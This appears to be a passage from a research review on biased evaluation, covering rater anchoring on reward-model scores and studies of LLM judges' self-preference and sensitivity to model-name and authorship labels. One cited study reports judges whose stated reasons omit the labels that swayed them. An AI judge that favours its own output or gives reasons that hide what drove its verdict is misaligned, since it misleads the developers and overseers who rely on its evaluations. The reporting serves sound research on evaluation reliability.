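Hiding scores can make ratings less accurate if the machine is more accurate than the rater. If the reward model in the example were right 90% of the time, copying 30% of its scores would raise the rater's accuracy from 75% to 79.5%. But the rater would still confirm 47.5% of the reward model's errors, which are the errors a developer most needs to find.

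Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a better way to combine human and AI judgments. They had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Using their votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, even though the raters had worked without any help.

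The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and did not make them less accurate on sentences the AI had got wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. When raters saw only the search results and quotes, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

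Even evidence stopped helping in a later round, when raters had more practice. In that round, adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone.

These results are about facts, for which the researchers had reliable answers. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate about preferences. A reward score cannot correct a rater who prefers a shorter explanation in the way that a quoted source can correct one who believes a false date.

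Experience may not teach raters when to ignore a machine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. The accuracy of the first three tables made no difference to how they treated the next seven. People with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors in place, while those with a negative view changed more correct entries but were more accurate overall. This comparison is tentative because more than half of the participants had not answered the questions about attitudes. It suggests that some raters would copy the machine more than others, which would make the copying harder to correct for afterwards.

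A developer who wants raters to have help can record an unaided vote first:

1. The rater sees the prompt and both answers in random order, without scores, and votes. The site locks this vote.
2. The site shows relevant evidence, such as passages from sources, and the rater can vote again.
3. For a small random sample of pairs, the site also shows the reward scores and asks once more.

The locked vote can train the reward model, except where the evidence reveals a factual error. Votes cast after raters see a score should stay out of the training data. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. *First Impressions* (2026) offers some support from online shopping, where AI summaries influenced people's opinions of products more when they came before customer reviews than after.

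The third step gives an estimate of copying. In the original example, the rater and the reward model disagree on 40% of pairs. If the rater switches to the model's choice on 30% of those pairs, after subtracting the switches people make when they just get a second chance, the copying rate is 30%. But some of these switches may not be copying, because real scores contain some information, and a score may prompt the rater to reread an answer and find a mistake.

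Random scores would separate the two because they are unrelated to quality. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses this design with AI judges. Some receive only the work to grade, some are also told that it is a revision, and some are given a random earlier grade as well. Those grades are always below the pass mark, so they can only test the effect of a low score. An experiment with people should use both high and low scores, and tell participants afterwards that the scores were random.

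Raters should rarely see real scores, even after they vote. A rater who saw them after every pair would soon learn what the reward model scores highly, and could then vote the same way on later pairs without seeing a score.

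## AI judges with and without model names

Developers now often ask a language model, rather than a person, to score answers or pick the better one. Researchers can repeatedly show such an AI judge the same text under different model names to measure how much each name changes its verdict. AI judges may also favour answers they wrote themselves, even when the names are hidden. Researchers call this bias self-preference, and most human raters can't have it.

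### Swapping ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for the same ten titles. Each model then chose the best of the three posts for every title and rated all the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts with no model names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. The table shows how often each judge chose its own posts. Random choice would give 33%.

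| Judge | No names | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% (as ChatGPT), 18% (as Gemini) |

Votes changed by up to 50 percentage points between conditions, and quality ratings by up to 12. Informativeness ratings changed most. Conciseness ratings hardly changed, perhaps because a judge can see how long a post is.

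Saraf and colleagues write that judges favoured whatever they believed was their own work, but Gemini's votes don't fit this. It chose its own posts 11% of the time when they were labelled "Gemini" and 51% of the time when they were labelled "Claude", so it seems to have been biased against the first name and towards the second. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the study used only ten titles and gives no confidence intervals. All three names also changed at once, so a post could gain votes because a rival had been given a less favoured name.

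### "Your own" and "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticise this use of real names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* because it mixes self-preference with reputation. If Claude votes for a post labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may share other models' good opinion of Claude. The vote could also come from the post itself, either because the judge recognises its own style or because it wrote the best post.

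Their experiment avoided both problems. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, without writing anything themselves. Each model did this 30 times. The wording was therefore the same whichever model had chosen it, but the models' choices differed enough for simple software to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

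Without labels, self-preference largely disappeared. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections among the highest. Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining advantage was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18, but when the researchers let self-preference vary between judges, they found no significant average effect among all ten.

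The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge that each one was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Every selection appeared under both the true label and the false one.

| Average score out of 7 | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

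The label changed scores by 0.43 points, while the true source of the selection had no measurable effect. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another" model's. The labels named no company, so a company's reputation can't explain these differences.

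The effect also appeared with written text, though it was smaller and less uniform. When the same ten models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points out of 10 and lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

A label can even make a judge harsher on work it is told is its own. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics. Three of the four agreed slightly less when told that they had written the statements. One reason may be that a label changes what a judge expects the author to say. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek rated its agreement with two statements supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when it saw no source. When told that it had written them, it rated its agreement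 at 0%, on the grounds that they contradicted the One-China policy.

### Two summaries from the same model

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge 1,000 pairs of document summaries. One language model wrote both summaries in each pair, but the researchers labelled one "LLM" and the other "TradML" (traditional machine learning). Without labels, the judges chose the first summary between 46% and 55% of the time. With labels, three of the five chose the "LLM" summary every time. The paper reports that the labels shifted choices by 29 to 51 percentage points, although its vote counts give a maximum of 49.

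It is less clear that the judges were responding to what the labels meant. If they favoured the label "LLM", swapping the labels should have sent most votes to the other summary. In one set of results, the judges still chose the first summary at least 75% of the time after the swap. In another, the swap shifted votes towards the second summary by only 21 to 25 points. Uninformative labels also moved three judges more than 40 points towards the first summary. When the two summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie about 98% of the time whatever the labels. The test is therefore better evidence that labels can disturb a small model's choice between summaries of similar quality than that such models favour the name "LLM".

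Tapwal and colleagues almost removed the label effect by having the judge write notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then rank them. The labels then shifted at most 1% of votes. But the judges called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs ties, so much of the improvement came from judges not picking a winner. Asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, without first committing to written notes, produced a larger label effect than simply asking for a verdict.

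Reading a judge's explanations would not reveal the problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two texts and give a reason. The judges favoured texts labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", but the share of their reasons that mentioned the source was rarely above 2%. Dates had a similar effect. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points depending on which piece was dated 2025 and which 1950, and none of its reasons mentioned the date.

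### Medical answers ranked with and without names

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference on the 620 doctors' questions from the physician study of OpenEvidence. Eight models answered every question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The same eight models then ranked the answers to each question from first to eighth, without names and in random order. The main measure was:

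self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's self-preference is +2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, the score separates self-preference from the quality of the writing. This matters for a strong model such as Claude Opus 5, which ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals. The other judges also put those answers near the top, so Claude's self-preference was only 0.97 places.

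All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). This preference ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was about the same when the judges ranked the answers without any scoring criteria, so the criteria had not caused the preference.

For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the same answers with every model's true name showing:

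| | Self-preference in places |
|---|---|
| Names hidden | 1.240 |
| Names shown | 1.146 |
| Change | −0.094 (95% interval −0.148 to −0.040) |

Showing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%, so hiding them gave no protection against it. The judges must have been responding mainly to something in the answers, perhaps style or shared opinions about good medical advice. A judge might also have ranked its own answer highly for a sound clinical reason that the others missed. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physician review that could help settle this.

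### Why names mattered so much in one study and so little in another

The change of 0.094 places and the swings of 50 points don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. The medical measure leaves out any effect that a name has on all judges alike. If seeing "Claude" moved Claude's answers up one place in every judge's ranking, the leaderboard would change but Claude's self-preference would not. The medical paper doesn't report how much the overall ranking changed when the names appeared, so its result can't show that names have little influence on rankings.

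The studies' results are more similar when the same kind of measure is applied to the blog posts. Without names, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time, while the other two judges chose them 7% and 12% of the time, a gap of about 36 points. With true names, Gemini chose them 11% of the time and the others hardly ever did, a gap of about 11 points. True names therefore reduced Gemini's self-preference here too, even though its posts lost most of their votes. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under true names, but the other two judges each chose them at least 54% of the time, so most of Claude's apparent self-preference was an opinion that all three judges shared.

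The medical study also used only true names. Each name appeared on text in that model's usual style, so it may have added little to what the judges were already responding to. False names pair one model's text with another model's name, which makes the influence of each easier to see. A medical version with false names would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol still favoured its own answers when they were labelled as Claude's.

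The tasks also differed in how much a label could sway the judges. The judges considered some medical answers much better than others. Claude Opus 5 came first in 69% of all rankings, and the two Qwen models usually came near the bottom. A label has less effect on lopsided comparisons like these than on the story selections, which Chae and colleagues had matched for quality.

Finally, "your own selection" is a much clearer label than a model's name. A judge can tell from a name that it wrote an answer only if it knows its own name, and a new model may not. In the authorship experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 could usually name the company behind a text but never the exact model if that model came out in 2026. A judge that sees "Claude Opus 5" on an answer might recognise the model family without knowing that the name is its own.

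The two blinded results differ because the medical answers were written by the models, while the story selections contained none of their writing. Self-preference was strong for the medical answers and absent for the story selections, which suggests that most of it comes from wording or from opinions expressed in the text, and that the models' taste in story ingredients was apparently not enough to produce it.

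### Rewriting answers to remove the clues

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise the style, changing the style should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this using multiple-choice questions about long passages, with known correct answers. Two models each chose an option and explained it, and one of them then judged which answer was better. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They ran each comparison in both orders and discarded it if the judge's choice changed. They call self-preference harmful when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one.

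Their first change was to have a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the nine judges then chose the rival's correct answer over their own wrong one.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

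The synonyms don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Thirty people showed no preference in 2,500 blinded comparisons of original and altered answers. The changes also affected judges less when the altered answer came from another model.

But the gains are modest, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Recognition can't fully explain this. A judge that misread the passage when answering will probably misread it again when judging, and would then prefer its own answer no matter who wrote it. The change also hurt some judges' performance, because it can make them less likely to choose their own answer when it is right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

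Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall further, and the judges became better at picking out the answer that was originally theirs. They argue that once both answers sound alike, a judge can only go by what the answers claim, and it chooses the one it agrees with.

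Another test supports the idea that style and agreement both matter. The researchers swapped the explanations, so the rival's correct option came with reasoning in the judge's words and the judge's wrong option came with reasoning in the rival's. The three stronger models in the main experiment then chose the correct option more often. Their own style apparently influenced them more than their earlier answer did in some cases.

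Rewriting can't hide an opinion without changing the answer. It is simpler not to let a model judge its own work, as Mahbub and Feng also recommend. Leaving out other models from the same company is a sensible precaution. In the medical study, judges ranked their company's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much they favoured the other answer.

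### Which results carry over to people

The literary study of Queneau's exercises gives the most direct comparison, because 13 AI judges did the same task as the human readers. Both groups favoured whichever passage carried the human label, but the AI judges did so much more strongly:

| | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4's passage, no labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Chose it with true labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
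| Chose it with swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and true labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |
| Label term *b* | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The human label raised a text's rating by about 125 Elo points among the AI judges and 48 among people. The AI judges' bias was about as strong when the two labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have learned people's prejudice against machine-made art from their training data, including preference votes.

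Labels sometimes bias people more than they bias AI judges. In the experiment on faulty arguments, a human label raised people's ratings by almost a point out of 5. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels. Perhaps the models relied less on the label because they could check an argument for a fallacy more reliably than they could judge a literary style. They also rated one comment at a time, while the literary judges saw the two labels side by side.

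In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people and eight AI judges health answers labelled as human or AI work. All eight AI judges gave the same answers higher trust ratings when they were labelled as human. The people did too, but only by 0.13 points out of 5. Eye-tracking showed that people looked longer at the text when it was labelled as AI, so they seem to have checked those answers more carefully.

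Tests on AI judges can therefore suggest which labels might bias human raters, but not by how much. The judges' ranking of the names is even less likely to carry over to people. Three models in 2025 rated "Claude" above "Gemini", but that is weak evidence of what French students or American doctors think of either company.

Most raters didn't write either answer, so the effect of "your own" doesn't apply to them. The closest case is a rater who has edited one of the drafts. Having a second rater compare the drafts instead removes the effect of knowing that a draft is one's own, but a rater with similar tastes may still favour the editor's choices.

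People who use one chatbot every day may show a milder form of the self-preference that AI judges show when model names are hidden. The medical study's method could measure this. Regular users of a model and people who have never used it would rank the same unnamed answers, then rank a second set labeled with the true model names. A gap between the two groups on the unnamed answers would come from taste or recognition, as it might in the physician study. If the gap were larger on the named answers, the increase would measure the effect of loyalty that hiding the names had removed.
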